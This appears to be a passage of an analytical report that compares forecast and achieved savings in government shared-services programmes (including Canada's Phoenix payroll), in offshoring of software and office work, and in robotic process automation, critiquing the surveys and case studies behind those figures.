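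The Cabinet Office later told the National Audit Office that earlier shared services strategies had "highly inaccurate costs and benefits", so it had deliberately not calculated overall figures for the next one (*Government shared services*, 2022). The auditors did not think this was sensible for such a large programme. The Cabinet Office still aimed to cut operating costs by 10% to 15%, but the auditors could not establish where those percentages came from. Major departments spent £525 million on back-office services in 2020–21, so cuts of that size would save about £53 million to £79 million a year.

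This third strategy groups departments into five "clusters", each with its own ERP system. In 2023 the Cabinet Office forecast savings of £1.8 billion over 15 years, according to Civil Service World's *MPs voice fears about Cabinet Office's latest shared-services drive*. The latest audit, the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026), puts the expected lifetime benefits at £1.0 billion after costs. The two forecasts may use different definitions, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a downgrade. The Treasury has committed £1.15 billion, and departments have incurred costs of £459 million since 2020.

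Even the new forecast depends on who joins. One cluster, Matrix, expects a net benefit of £185 million, but only £109 million if the Treasury and the Department for Education stay out. Neither has formally committed, and both already have modern ERP systems. The Treasury, which is funding the programme, thinks Matrix has overstated the benefits of the Treasury joining.

Four of the five clusters are still installing their systems, and the last department is due to join in March 2029. The Overseas cluster has been running since December 2023, but when the auditors examined its stated net benefit of £19.4 million, the figure still came from a 2021 business case. The National Audit Office warned that, without urgent changes, the government will not achieve the full benefits it planned.

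### Canada's Phoenix payroll

In 2009 Canada's government began replacing its 40-year-old payroll system and moving the pay staff of 46 departments and agencies into one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) gives a budget of 310 million Canadian dollars and expected savings of about $70 million a year from 2016–17, enough to recover the budget in less than four and a half years. The savings were to come largely from cutting pay positions from about 1,200 to 550, automating manual work and entering data only once.

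The government centralised its pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors, between May 2012 and early 2016. It then introduced the new software, Phoenix, in February 2016.

In spring 2012 IBM, the main contractor, said that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and install, but the approved budget for this work was $155 million. The executives in charge did not ask for more money and instead removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They also shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling it would have delayed the launch. They never recalculated the expected savings.

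The Auditor General of Canada later reviewed 111 of the functions that pay advisers needed and found that 30 had been missing at launch. A fifth of the other 81 had failed testing, and nobody had retested them.

Phoenix nevertheless appears to have met its budget. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that the government initially spent $309 million to create it.

About 30% of employees had errors in their 6 April 2016 pay, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017 the government had overpaid or underpaid its employees by more than $520 million in total, and over 494,500 pay requests were waiting. The department in charge then had to hire and train more pay advisers, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

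The new pay arrangement was supposed to save $700 million in its first ten years. CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025) reported that a senior official put the cost of fixing the pay problems at more than $5 billion. The realisation ratio is therefore far below zero.

The promised automation is also incomplete. In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, the pay centre processed 104,000 transactions, 79,000 of them manually.

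It is less clear how much the staff cuts contributed. In *Ten years after Phoenix*, PIPSC blames the government for cutting experienced pay advisers before the system was ready, but as a public service union it has an interest in protecting such jobs. The deputy minister told a parliamentary committee that the government had underestimated how hard it would be to change staffing and software at once. The 2018 audit blamed poor project management and did not examine how the government centralised the advisers.

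Software that couldn't process retroactive pay would probably have caused many errors even with all 1,200 advisers in place. But more experienced staff could have corrected them faster, so the cuts probably made a bad launch worse. One test would be to compare the pay centre's error rates with those of the 55 departments and agencies that also moved to Phoenix but kept their own pay staff, about 800 advisers in all.

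### The replacement for Phoenix

Canada is replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce, at a preliminary estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. That excludes what departments will spend on switching, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The government expects Dayforce to lower the cost of processing pay, but Public Services and Procurement Canada was still deciding how to measure the savings and had not planned any indicator that would compare processing costs with those under Phoenix. In May 2026 it agreed to develop one.

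The new measure will need to be defined carefully, as the figures on pay errors show. The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate by the end of 2025, while the Auditor General of Canada reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. Both figures can be right, because if 98.4% of fortnightly payments are correct and errors fall at random, about a third of employees will have at least one error in a year.

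The department has also shortened the schedule for Dayforce by three years, to March 2031, partly to avoid paying to run two payroll systems for longer. The auditors warned that this could leave less time for testing and for clearing old cases, which numbered over 233,000 in September 2025. Phoenix's costs may also become harder to track. The Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, recommended ending public reporting of them, and PSAC, another union, objected in its statement *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*.

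### Would companies do better?

Companies probably achieve more of their forecast savings than these governments did, but the evidence doesn't show how much more. The McKinsey and Oxford database can't be used to compare the two, because almost none of its public-sector projects had measured their benefits.

The British auditors compared the first five centres with a 2007 study by the Hackett Group, a consulting firm. In that study, companies typically saved more than 20% by sharing services and recovered their investment in less than five years. Only the Justice centre had a payback period about as short. But the study gives the savings companies achieved without their original forecasts, so it can't be used to calculate a realisation ratio. Firms with successful centres may also have been keener to take part.

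Some of the obstacles were specific to government. The largest single cause of the British shortfalls was that the Cabinet Office could not force departments to join, whereas a chief executive can order every division to use one payroll system by a certain date. Some public bodies would also have had to pay value-added tax they could not recover on a centre's services, and a centre could not carry over a surplus to fund improvements the next year. Canada had to negotiate simpler pay rules with unions, and it was still customising Dayforce in 2025 because it had not reached agreement.

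Other causes are just as likely in a company. Managers can cut functions to stay within budget but leave the savings forecast unchanged, or stop measuring once a project has broken even. In a group that has grown through acquisitions, subsidiaries may also resist a common system, much as British departments did. The British results are therefore a better guide to such groups than to companies with a single head office and standard processes.

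Auditors may also have chosen some of these programmes because they were in trouble. The Auditor General of Canada chooses topics for their "significance", and Phoenix, a payroll system that underpaid tens of thousands of people, was clearly significant. It is therefore good evidence of how badly a programme can go, but not of how often programmes go that badly.

This problem is smaller for the first British centres. The auditors covered five of the eight and left out the other three for reasons unrelated to savings: one was being reorganised, one did not serve central government and one was concentrating on its own department's operations. Only three of the five had usable results, so the sample gives a rough base rate at best, but the auditors do not appear to have chosen centres because they had failed.

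## Offshoring of office and software work

Offshoring moves work to a cheaper country rather than automating it, but companies approved it on similar forecasts, often for the same payroll, accounting and IT work. The evidence on companies is also better than it is for shared service centres, because researchers collected both expected and achieved savings for hundreds of private-sector projects.

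### From a wage gap to a net saving

The case for offshoring began with hourly wages. McKinsey Global Institute's *Offshoring* put the cost of a software developer at $60 an hour in the United States and $6 in India, or 90% less. Šmite and van Solingen studied a Dutch software company and its Indian supplier. In *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* (2015), they warned that anyone who looked only at salaries could naively hope for savings that large.

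Lower offshore wages reduce the cost only of the work that is moved, and moving it creates new work for the client. *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs Between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) examined six projects that a large German financial company had outsourced to Indian suppliers. Besides paying the suppliers, the company had to use its own staff's time to specify what the software should do (and sometimes design it), teach the suppliers' staff about its business and existing systems, check their work, and coordinate the two teams.

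One project helped replace a current-account system that the company had built up over almost 30 years. The business case was based on the supplier doing 60% of the work, but according to a manager, the company's own staff ended up doing 70%.

The table combines those shares with an invented wage gap of 60%, so the supplier charges 40% of what the same hours cost in house. The team originally costs $1 million a year, and the total amount of work stays the same.

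| Situation | Own staff | Supplier | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: supplier does everything | $0 | $400,000 | 60% |
| Business case: supplier does 60% | $400,000 | $240,000 | 36% |
| Result: supplier does 30%, paid by the hour | $700,000 | $120,000 | 18% |
| Result: supplier does 30%, at the fixed price for 60% | $700,000 | $240,000 | 6% |

The last row matches the German project more closely because that project had a fixed price. The company pays the supplier for 60% of the work but does half of that share itself. The headline saving falls from 60% to 6%, and the realisation ratio against the business case is 0.17.

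The remaining $60,000 has to cover travel, redundancies and staff turnover at the supplier. In *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing*, Overby advised companies to expect an extra 3% to 5% for layoffs and related costs, or up to $12,000 if the percentage applies to the supplier's bill. In *Outsourcing av kjernekompetanse*, Krekling (2018) reviewed research that put typical staff turnover in India at 15% to 20% a year, so a client working with ten supplier staff would have to train one or two replacements annually. If the company's own staff needed about 9% more hours than the table assumes, the whole saving would disappear even without these costs.

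This calculation is rough because the company didn't record the hours its staff spent supporting the supplier. One manager described days of 14 to 16 hours that nobody took into account. If salaried staff absorb extra work, the accounts can show a larger saving than the table does, because the added hours don't raise spending. The company also didn't check its forecasts. A manager on another of the six projects said that "nobody has paid attention to this business case ever again".

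Dibbern and colleagues rated the extra costs as high on two projects, low on one and in between on the other three. These costs were generally highest where the supplier needed to understand processes specific to the company. The old current-account system contained business rules that even the business unit no longer knew about, whereas a web portal for corporate customers mostly needed general technical skills. Inexperienced supplier staff and high turnover also added costs, but there was little sign that suppliers had tried to exploit the client. The researchers deliberately selected projects with high and low extra costs, so the sample can't show how common high extra costs are.

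Executives could have known about many of these costs in advance. In CIO's *IT offshoring savings declined for past five years*, Arie Lewin, a Duke University professor who studied offshoring, described two companies that had commissioned McKinsey reports covering the hidden costs in detail. He said most of their executives did not read or take in more than the first two or three sections.

Lewin also said that in most locations the wage advantage dissipates over three years. That seems too strong, because closing a 60% gap in three years would require the supplier's wages to rise about 36% a year faster than wages at home. But even if they rose only 7% a year faster, the gap would shrink to 51% in three years, and a five-year business case that assumed a constant gap would overstate the savings.

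### Forecasts and results for 531 projects

The most useful data come from the Offshoring Research Network, a group of scholars and organisations that has surveyed companies since 2004. By June 2011 its database covered roughly 1,850 companies and more than 3,000 projects (Duke Today, *Survey*, 2012). *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) analysed 531 projects at 183 US and European firms, presumably those that had answered the necessary questions. The most common types of work were IT services, call centres and engineering. Just under half of the projects were captive, meaning the firm used its own unit abroad, and outside suppliers ran the rest.

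On average, achieved savings fell short of expected savings by 6.7 percentage points.

| Shortfall | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Up to 10 percentage points | 27% |
| More than 10 percentage points | 21% |

Few projects had a shortfall close to the mean of 6.7 points. Since about half had no shortfall, the others must have fallen short by about 14 points on average. The worst fifth must have fallen short by at least 19 points on average, even if every project in the middle group missed by the full 10. A company that subtracted 6.7 points from every forecast would therefore underestimate savings on about half of its projects and greatly overestimate them on some of the others.

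The researchers were studying hidden costs, so they excluded the few projects that saved more than expected. The mean shortfall therefore overstates the typical forecast error. They don't report how many projects they excluded, but if they excluded 30 that beat their forecasts by 10 points on average, including those projects would lower the mean from 6.7 to 5.8 points.

Respondents also reported their expectations after the projects had started, so faulty memories may have made the shortfall look smaller. But many projects may have been surveyed too early, which would make the shortfall look larger. The projects had been running for only about seven months on average, and each additional month was associated with a shortfall about 0.4 points smaller. This may be because savings grew as the new staff learned the work, or because respondents' memories of the original target faded.

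Outsourced projects fell short of their forecast savings by a mean of 7.9 points, compared with 5.3 for captive ones. The two achieved about the same savings, but companies had expected more from outsourcing. Suppliers' sales teams may have raised expectations, or companies may have overlooked the cost of managing a supplier.

Larsen and colleagues also tested whether complexity explained the shortfalls. For captive projects, shortfalls were larger at firms with more extensive offshoring, which the researchers measured by combining the number of services, countries and offshore employees. For outsourced projects, the difficulty of the task mattered more. (The difficulty scores came from suppliers' ratings of each type of service, so they may not fit every project.)

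Experience and process redesign helped with complex offshoring but did little for simple projects. In captive projects, complexity was less strongly linked to shortfalls at firms that had offshored for longer, and where redesigning work processes had been an important reason for the project. Redesign had a similar effect on difficult outsourced tasks, but the evidence that experience helped with them was weaker.

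These factors are of limited use for correcting a forecast. The full statistical model, which also included distance, language and type of service, explained 13% of the variation in shortfalls across all projects. When the researchers analysed captive and outsourced projects separately, the model explained 34% of the variation for captive projects and 20% for outsourced ones.

In a later survey, *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, Larsen (2016) asked Danish and Swedish firms about their latest offshoring project, which made it harder for them to pick a favourite. Implementation costs were lower than expected in 12% of the 224 projects, as expected in 60% and higher in 28%. Without the projects that did better than expected, which the earlier study also left out, 31% cost more than expected, compared with 48% that fell short in the earlier study.

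However, the two surveys are not directly comparable. Larsen asked about costs on a seven-point scale, so the answers do not show how large the errors were. An implementation can also cost what was expected but save less than expected. Of the projects, 62% involved production tasks such as assembly and only 23% involved services. Office and software work may be harder to predict because more of the necessary knowledge is unwritten.

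### How much of the promised saving arrived

Larsen and colleagues do not report the mean expected or achieved saving, so the shortfall of 6.7 points can't be converted into a realisation ratio. They write that firms achieved "6.7 percent less savings" than expected, which a reader could mistake for a ratio of 0.93. They also give a range of 25% to 100% of expected savings, but this seems to confuse percentage points with percentages of the expected saving. The largest shortfall was 75 points, and a project that was expected to save 80% and fell short by 75 points would have achieved about 6% of the expected saving.

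The nearest available figures are from Duke's offshoring survey, in which average savings from offshoring IT services fell from around 38% to 27%, according to CIO. If companies fell 6.7 points short of their expectations in both periods, they would have expected savings of about 45% and 34%, and achieved 85% and 80% of those amounts. This calculation combines different samples, and the 6.7-point shortfall covers call centres and engineering as well as IT, but it suggests that the typical company in this research achieved roughly four-fifths of its expected saving.

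That is better than the ratio of about 0.61 for IT projects in the McKinsey and Oxford database. One likely reason is that a supplier's price is in the contract before the work starts, while the benefits of a new system depend on how people use it. Companies that answer a university's survey on the subject may also be better at offshoring than most.

The consultancy Ventoro gave a much lower estimate in a 2005 report, for which it surveyed more than 5,000 executives. The average saving was just over 9%, or about 19% among projects that Ventoro counted as successes, according to IT World Canada. eWeek reported that many companies had expected to save 35% to 40% or more. The ratio of actual to expected savings was therefore about 0.25 overall and about 0.5 among the successes.

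These ratios are probably too low, because Ventoro's president, Phillip Hatch, was describing what people generally expected, and the companies in the survey may have put smaller savings in their business cases. The reports also differ about what the 9% means. eWeek says it is the share of savings that came from lower labour costs. This fits CIO Insight's *Offshore Outsource Savings Can Be Elusive, Survey Shows*, which attributes 46% of savings to better processes and 45% to quality, leaving 9%. Either the survey produced two similar figures or somebody confused them. Hatch's comment about the 19% supports reading the 9% as the average saving.

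Ventoro's data are more useful on failures. CIO Insight reported that 28% of projects raised costs and 25% produced no significant saving. Dibbern and colleagues also cite studies in which about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more, but Hatch wrote one of those studies, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

destinationCRM's *Offshoring Not Such a Grand Exodus After All* cites another survey, in which 10% of companies that had outsourced abroad reported no savings, 38% saved less than 15%, and 42% saved more than 20%. The median saving was therefore between 15% and 20%. A company that had planned on 35% but saved 15% to 20% would have a ratio of actual to planned savings of 0.43 to 0.57.

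Academic research has not settled the matter. Krekling cites a review by Šmite, Calefato and Wohlin of more than 500 articles on global software development, which found that only 14% of the articles presented evidence on whether companies had achieved savings. A ratio of 0.8 is probably reasonable for an established company moving routine work. It is probably too high for a first project or one that depends on knowledge of the company's own systems.

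### The cost of getting started

Krekling followed one such first project, at a Norwegian company that tried outsourcing software development for about 11 weeks in late 2017. The company mainly wanted more development capacity, and its business case put the supplier's hourly rate at about 1,600 Norwegian kroner (NOK) including tax, compared with NOK 850 for its own staff. The pilot was therefore unlikely to save money, but it shows how well the company could predict the cost of working with a distant supplier.

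| | Plan | Actual | Actual divided by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own hours | 360 | 806 | 2.2 |
| Supplier's coordination hours | 90 | 283 | 3.1 |
| Supplier's development and testing hours | 300 | 1,126 | 3.8 |
| Total hours, including travel | 750 | 2,218 | 3.0 |
| Total cost | NOK 1.44m | NOK 2.64m | 1.8 |

The company spent 183% of its planned amount, an overrun of 83%, which the thesis wrongly describes as a 183% overrun. The plan had included a 10% allowance for unexpected costs. The company had anticipated most of the types of cost, including travel, equipment and its own staff's time, but misjudged the amounts.

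The supplier's developers had three days of introductory meetings, which was too little time to learn the business. They lacked access to some systems and were used to fixed deadlines, while the Norwegian team preferred to deliver each task when it was ready. The Norwegian team's lead developer had to meet with the supplier's developers every day. Staff guessed that they could have done the development themselves in 150 to 200 hours, but the same team had estimated 300 hours for the supplier, which was far too low.

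The Norwegian staff thought that the supplier's team became much more productive during the pilot, so it would be too pessimistic to assume that a long contract would keep needing three times the planned hours. But the 11-week pilot was too short to reveal the cost of replacing supplier staff who leave. The supplier had already warned that its developers might move to other clients' projects, which would mean training new ones.

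### Jobs that could move and jobs that did

Some famous forecasts also covered offshoring across the whole US economy. In 2002 the research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs, or roughly 30 million to 40 million, were potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two.

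Forrester forecast how many jobs would move offshore, so its forecast would be wrong if far fewer did. Blinder ranked occupations by how easily people could do the work from another country, and explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would actually move. Blinder's estimate of 30 million to 40 million offshorable jobs could therefore be correct even if none of them moved. It was an upper limit, and anyone who quoted it as expected job losses was misreading it.

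The extra costs described above help explain why so many jobs that could have moved offshore didn't. A German bank could have its software written in India, but it may save very little if its own staff have to explain how the old system works. Companies may also want to keep some work close to customers or avoid depending on a supplier.

Early surveys suggested that offshoring was still small. destinationCRM reported a survey in which 18% of respondents were outsourcing, and companies that had sent work overseas had moved an average of 6% of their workforce. If the companies were of similar size and all of that outsourcing was abroad, about 1% of all respondents' jobs had moved. CIO reported that 34% of companies in the Duke survey had laid off local staff because of offshoring. That understates how many companies affected domestic employment, because a growing company can hire abroad instead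 of at home without laying anyone off. Lewin said that the ratio of offshore to domestic employees was small in most industries but very high in software development.

Forrester's forecast is still difficult to check, because the US government has never kept a full count of jobs that companies move abroad. The government asked employers about relocated work in its survey of mass layoffs, but the survey covered only layoffs of at least 50 people and ended in 2013. Total employment figures don't help much, because the forecast implied that about 250,000 jobs a year would move abroad, while US employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people a year.

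Blinder's list of occupations is easier to follow over time. Adam Ozimek, then an economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, revisited it in 2019 and found that the mass job losses many people had feared had not happened. Instead, more people in those occupations were working from home. Upwork makes money from remote work, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible because a job that can be done from another country can usually also be done from home.

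## Robotic process automation

RPA's promoters first compared it with offshoring. HfS Research, a firm that studies outsourcing, estimated that a company could replace an $80,000 office worker with an offshore worker for $30,000, or with a software robot for $15,000 or less. Mondaq's *Automation For The People* describes a 2015 Deloitte report that put a robot's cost at about 10% of an employee's. The report also suggested that companies could eventually automate more than half the roles in a typical finance department.

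Like the wage gap in offshoring, these price comparisons leave out the work that the company still has to do. Some of the job forecasts were also too vague to check. KPMG's *Bots in the back office* (2016) forecast that RPA could affect 100 million knowledge workers by 2025. A robot that saves a clerk ten minutes a day affects that clerk, so this number is little help in estimating changes in jobs or costs.

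### How a robot handles an invoice

A software robot uses the same screens as a clerk. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation*, explain that a company gives the robot a user name and password, and it logs in and out of each system as a person would. An invoice might go through these steps:

1. The robot opens the accounts mailbox at a set time and finds an invoice attached to an email.
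2. It copies the supplier's name, the order number and the amount. If the invoice is a scan, another program first turns the image into text.
3. It logs in to the ERP system and looks up the order.
4. It applies fixed rules, such as "if the amount matches the order and the warehouse has recorded the delivery, approve the invoice".
5. If the invoice passes, the robot fills in the payment form. If not, it puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk.

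A robot is much quicker and cheaper to install than new core software because the company doesn't have to alter its ERP system. But the robot only follows rules, and Deloitte's *The robots are here* (2016) warned that it needs one for every exception. A missing order number or a half-delivered order will stop it unless somebody has written a rule for that case. Deloitte's *The robots are waiting*, based on a 2018 survey, advised companies to automate the simple cases first and deal with exceptions later, which leaves clerks to process the hardest invoices in the meantime.

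The share of invoices automated can be a misleading measure of the time saved. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 invoices are simple and take a clerk 3 minutes each, while the other 200 take 12 minutes each. Each group takes 40 hours. A robot that processes all the simple invoices automates 80% of the invoices but saves only half the clerk's time.

If an ERP update moves the amount box on the screen, the robot may stop or type the amount in the wrong place. Clerks then have to process the simple invoices as well as the exceptions until a developer has repaired and tested the robot. If managers have already cut the team to the size needed for exceptions alone, unpaid invoices will pile up.

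### Deloitte's surveys, 2015 to 2022

Deloitte, which sells RPA services, has run the longest series of surveys of RPA's results. None of its respondents had adopted RPA in 2015, and 9% had by July 2016. From 2017 it also reported how many had reached "scale", meaning more than 50 robots or automations.

| Survey | Respondents | At scale | Cost reduction expected over three years | Cost reduction reported so far |
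|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 143 | – | – | 16% |
| September 2017 | 424 | 3% | – | – |
| June 2018 | 530 | 4% | – | – |
| May 2019 | 523 | 8% | 22% | 19% past the pilot stage, 27% at scale |
| Mid-2020 | 441 | 13% | 24% | 24% past the pilot stage |
| 2021–22 | 479 | – | 31% | 32% past the pilot stage |

Companies were far slower to expand RPA than to try it. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, which reports the 2017 survey, found that 53% of respondents had started on RPA, including those that had only investigated it or built a trial version. It predicted near-universal adoption within five years if the pace continued. In 2021–22, 74% of respondents were implementing RPA. That percentage may cover only the 341 who appear to have started automating, as a similar figure did in 2020. If so, it equals about 53% of all 479 respondents.

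The growth in scale is also hard to interpret. In 2018 Deloitte counted robots, but its *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019) counted automations, including machine learning. Some of the increase from 4% to 8% may therefore come from the broader definition. Even the number of robots is a poor measure of work done. Deloitte described a bank where about 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed about 500 robots for the same amount of work.

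Deloitte sometimes presented estimates as results. Its 2017 summary says that companies expected robots to provide 20% of their staff capacity, and that this matched the reality at companies already using them. But according to the body of the report, those companies had only estimated that robots could provide 20%. Companies using robots at scale had a target of 52%, and the report does not say how much of it they had reached.

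### Why the forecasts look accurate

In the last survey, the 2021–22 edition of Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence*, companies expected to cut costs by 31%, and those past the pilot stage said they had cut them by 32%. The report concluded that experienced companies had "no gap between the expectations and reality of cost reduction". Dividing the reported cut by the expected one gives a realisation ratio of 1.03, far better than for ERP or offshoring.

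But the 31% is a forecast for the following three years, while the 32% is what a more experienced group had already saved. To test the forecast, Deloitte would have to ask the same companies again in about 2025. Comparing the 2021–22 result with the 2019 forecast (32% against 22%, a ratio of 1.45) doesn't help much, because both the respondents and the technology had changed.

The reported savings also exclude companies that never got past a pilot. The 2019 survey gives an idea of how much this matters. The 2019 edition of Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* put the average saving at 27% for companies at scale, and the 2020 edition gave the 2019 average for all companies past the pilot stage as 19%. In the 2019 survey, 8% of respondents were at scale and 12% had between 11 and 50 automations. If both groups answered the savings question at similar rates, those with 11 to 50 automations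 saved about 14% on average.

| Companies in the 2019 survey | Reported saving | Divided by the 22% that companies expected |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 automations | 27% | 1.2 |
| All past the pilot stage | 19% | 0.86 |
| 11 to 50 automations | about 14% | about 0.6 |

More than a third of respondents were still running pilots and don't appear in these rows. In 2020 there were 161 pilots and 159 more advanced programmes. If the pilots had saved nothing, the average saving would have been 12% instead of 24%. That assumption is too pessimistic, since some pilots had only just begun and others must have saved something, but the true average for everyone who started was almost certainly below 24%.

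Deloitte reported that over half of the respondents in 2021–22 had not calculated any cost reduction. Companies with good results are probably more likely to calculate them, and executives who run automation programmes have a reason to overstate their savings. Deloitte also has a reason to publicise high savings because it sells automation services, and its 2019 and 2020 reports open with an advertisement for them.

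The surveys are still reasonable evidence that RPA can cut the cost of suitable work by about a quarter, but they don't show how often companies that start a programme achieve this.

### Payback periods

Deloitte's payback figures have the same problem, but they also reveal how expectations changed.

| Survey | Expected by companies running pilots | Reported by more advanced companies | Average for all |
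|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 9.3 months | 11.5 months | – |
| May 2019 | 15 months | 9 months (at scale only) | 13.3 months |
| Mid-2020 | 16 months | – | 13.4 months |
| 2021–22 | 22 months | – | 17.1 months |

In 2017 the more advanced companies had taken about 24% longer to recover their costs than those running pilots expected to. Deloitte suggested that some companies had underestimated the time and cost of installing robots. Of the 32 respondents who rated their results against their expectations, 63% said installation had been slower than expected, and about 60% said RPA had met or exceeded their expectations for cost reduction. In 2018 that second share rose to 81% of 81 respondents, but both samples are small.

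By 2019 the comparison had reversed. Companies using RPA at scale reported payback in 9 months, while those running pilots expected it to take 15. Deloitte took this as further evidence that RPA was exceeding expectations. A simpler explanation is that companies whose first robots paid off quickly were more likely to expand their use of RPA.

Expected payback at the pilot stage then rose to 22 months, more than double the 2017 figure. Deloitte attributed the latest rise to larger investments, which may be right, since companies were adding AI and other tools to their robots. Companies may also have learned to include costs that earlier business cases had left out. In 2020, half of the companies running pilots and 36% of the more advanced ones had not calculated a payback period.

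### A large saving in a small part of the company

The savings of 31% and 32% are reductions "in the areas targeted", not in a company's total costs. Deloitte's *Intelligent Automation Fuels Digital Ambitions* includes that phrase, but the main 2021–22 report omits it.

A company with total costs of $1 billion might automate departments that account for $100 million of them. If it cuts those departments' costs by 30%, it saves $30 million, or 3% of its total costs. An executive who had read that automation cuts costs by 30%, and applied that figure to the whole company, would have expected to save $300 million. Measured against that expectation, the realisation ratio is 0.1, even though the automation team delivered the 30% cut it promised.

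Deloitte's own example from the 2017 survey gives an even smaller share. Deloitte estimated that a company with revenue of about $20 billion and 50,000 employees could gain over $30 million a year, or about 0.15% of revenue, by automating 20% of the suitable work. If each employee costs $75,000 a year, that equals 400 jobs, less than 1% of the workforce.

A department can also report a saving that the company as a whole doesn't make. Deloitte described a manufacturer where more than 50 robots took on 30% of the work of collecting payments from customers. The company reported a fall of more than 30% in operating costs across several processes, but also said it had moved employees to "more complex and interesting tasks". It would still be paying anyone who had moved to another department.

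### Slow projects and broken robots

Pega, a software company, surveyed 509 decision makers in about 2019 and found much more trouble than Deloitte had. Broken robots had caused substantial problems for 87% of them, and 41% were spending more time and resources on maintenance than they had expected. Half said installation was harder and took longer than expected. It took 18 months on average, and only about a third of projects finished on schedule. Even so, 51% said the robots had improved operations, and 45% said they had lowered overall costs.

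Pega also has a commercial interest in these results. It sells both robots and a broader automation platform, and it used the survey to argue that companies should combine the two. The 87% includes any company that had a substantial problem with broken robots, however many of its other robots worked well. The 45% is perhaps more useful, since it suggests that lower overall costs were far from guaranteed. It isn't directly comparable with Deloitte's 81%, though, because Deloitte surveyed only companies past the pilot stage and asked whether their expectations had been met.

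Pega put the typical life of a robot at two to three years. A robot that recovers its cost in 9 months would have 15 to 27 months left to produce a net saving. If payback takes 22 months, as companies running pilots expected in 2021–22, only 2 to 14 months would be left, and a few expensive repairs could cancel the gain.

A slow build can undermine the business case for a small robot. According to the 2018 Deloitte report, automating a single task was commonly worth about $50,000, and building a robot of medium complexity took between 4 and 24 weeks. Deloitte's staffing example implies one developer and half an analyst per robot. If the $50,000 is a yearly saving and each person costs $2,500 a week, a 10-week build costs $37,500 and pays for itself in 9 months, while a 24-week build costs $90,000 and takes almost 22 months. These figures exclude licences and maintenance.

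Deloitte's respondents named "process fragmentation" as the biggest barrier to expansion, meaning that different offices do supposedly the same task in different ways. Each version then needs its own rules. A company may find hundreds of tasks that robots could do, most of which would save too little to justify building the robots.

Companies also left costs out of their calculations. Cognizant's *To maximize your intelligent automation investment* presents a 2023 survey in which the research firm Everest Group questioned 50 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Everest judged that 44% of the companies reported high returns without measuring their costs properly, while 28% had high returns and good measurements. Some companies left out their own developers because they treated them as a fixed cost, much as the German company in the offshoring study had ignored its own staff's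 extra hours.

The costs that companies tracked worst, such as training and quality checks, made up about 30% of the total. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and saves $1.5 million, a return of 50%. If the company leaves out 30% of the cost, it will report a return of 114%.

Executives told Everest that being unable to demonstrate a return was a common reason for abandoning automation. Everest doesn't say how many companies did so, and some may have dropped programmes that were worth keeping. But abandoned programmes are probably missing from Deloitte's averages as well, which adds to the survivor bias. Cognizant sells automation services and would benefit if companies decided they needed help with measurement.

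### Two companies with very high returns

The academics Mary Lacity and Leslie Willcocks published some of the most favourable case studies of RPA. With Andrew Craig, they studied a large European energy company that had 300 robots by 2015. Two people managed the robots, which handled about a million transactions a month and did the work of 600 people. The RPA supplier Blue Prism was the launch sponsor of the research, and the researchers chose the energy company as an example of successful RPA.

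The company first tried RPA in the mid-2000s, bought 10 robots in 2008 and had 85 by 2012. Some early projects were unsuitable for automation. The company also expected a new ERP system to make the robots unnecessary, but staff still had to do many tasks by hand in the new system, so the company brought the robots back.

The reported returns are hard to reconcile. Lacity and colleagues report that a typical project paid for itself in 12 months and had a one-year return on investment of 200%. On the usual definition, a project that has just recovered its cost after 12 months has a one-year return of zero. A return of 200% would mean that it had produced three times its cost, so at a steady rate it would have paid for itself in four months. They also report that the projects reduced costs by 200%, which is impossible because costs can't fall by more than 100%. The robots may well have been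 very profitable, but these figures don't show how profitable they were.

The other company is the British mobile operator O2. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016) reports annual returns of up to 200%. *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%*, from SSON, a network for shared services managers, gives a three-year return of 650% to 800% on more than 160 robots. The net benefit over those three years was £950,000.

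O2 is unusual because it also made a public forecast. Computer Weekly's *O2 automation cuts offshore dependence and saves millions* reported that O2 expected to save millions of pounds and to recover its investment in the first year, with "pure savings" in the second and third. If "millions" meant at least £2 million over the three years, the realisation ratio was no higher than 0.48. This is a rough estimate, because the forecast may have covered a longer period or counted savings before costs. SSON's *The ABC of RPA* put the first-year benefits at over £500,000, so O2 probably did recover its investment that year.

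A return of 650% to 800% on a net benefit of £950,000 implies a total cost of only £119,000 to £146,000. That is less than £1,000 per robot over three years, whereas HfS Research had put the price of a robot at up to $15,000. O2 may have negotiated a very low price, but more likely the calculation left out some costs, or the return and the net benefit cover different sets of processes. Even a return of 800% on such a small investment is a small saving for a national mobile operator.

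### Turning freed hours into cash

Companies that publish the hours their robots save often don't publish any resulting fall in spending. The Indonesian telecoms company Telkomsel automated around 100 processes and saved over 110,000 hours a month in 2021, according to Deloitte. At 160 hours a month per employee, that is the work of nearly 700 full-time employees. Deloitte gives no cash figure and lists lower outsourcing costs among the benefits Telkomsel still hoped to achieve. The cash saving could therefore be anything from almost nothing to the full cost of employing those 700 people.

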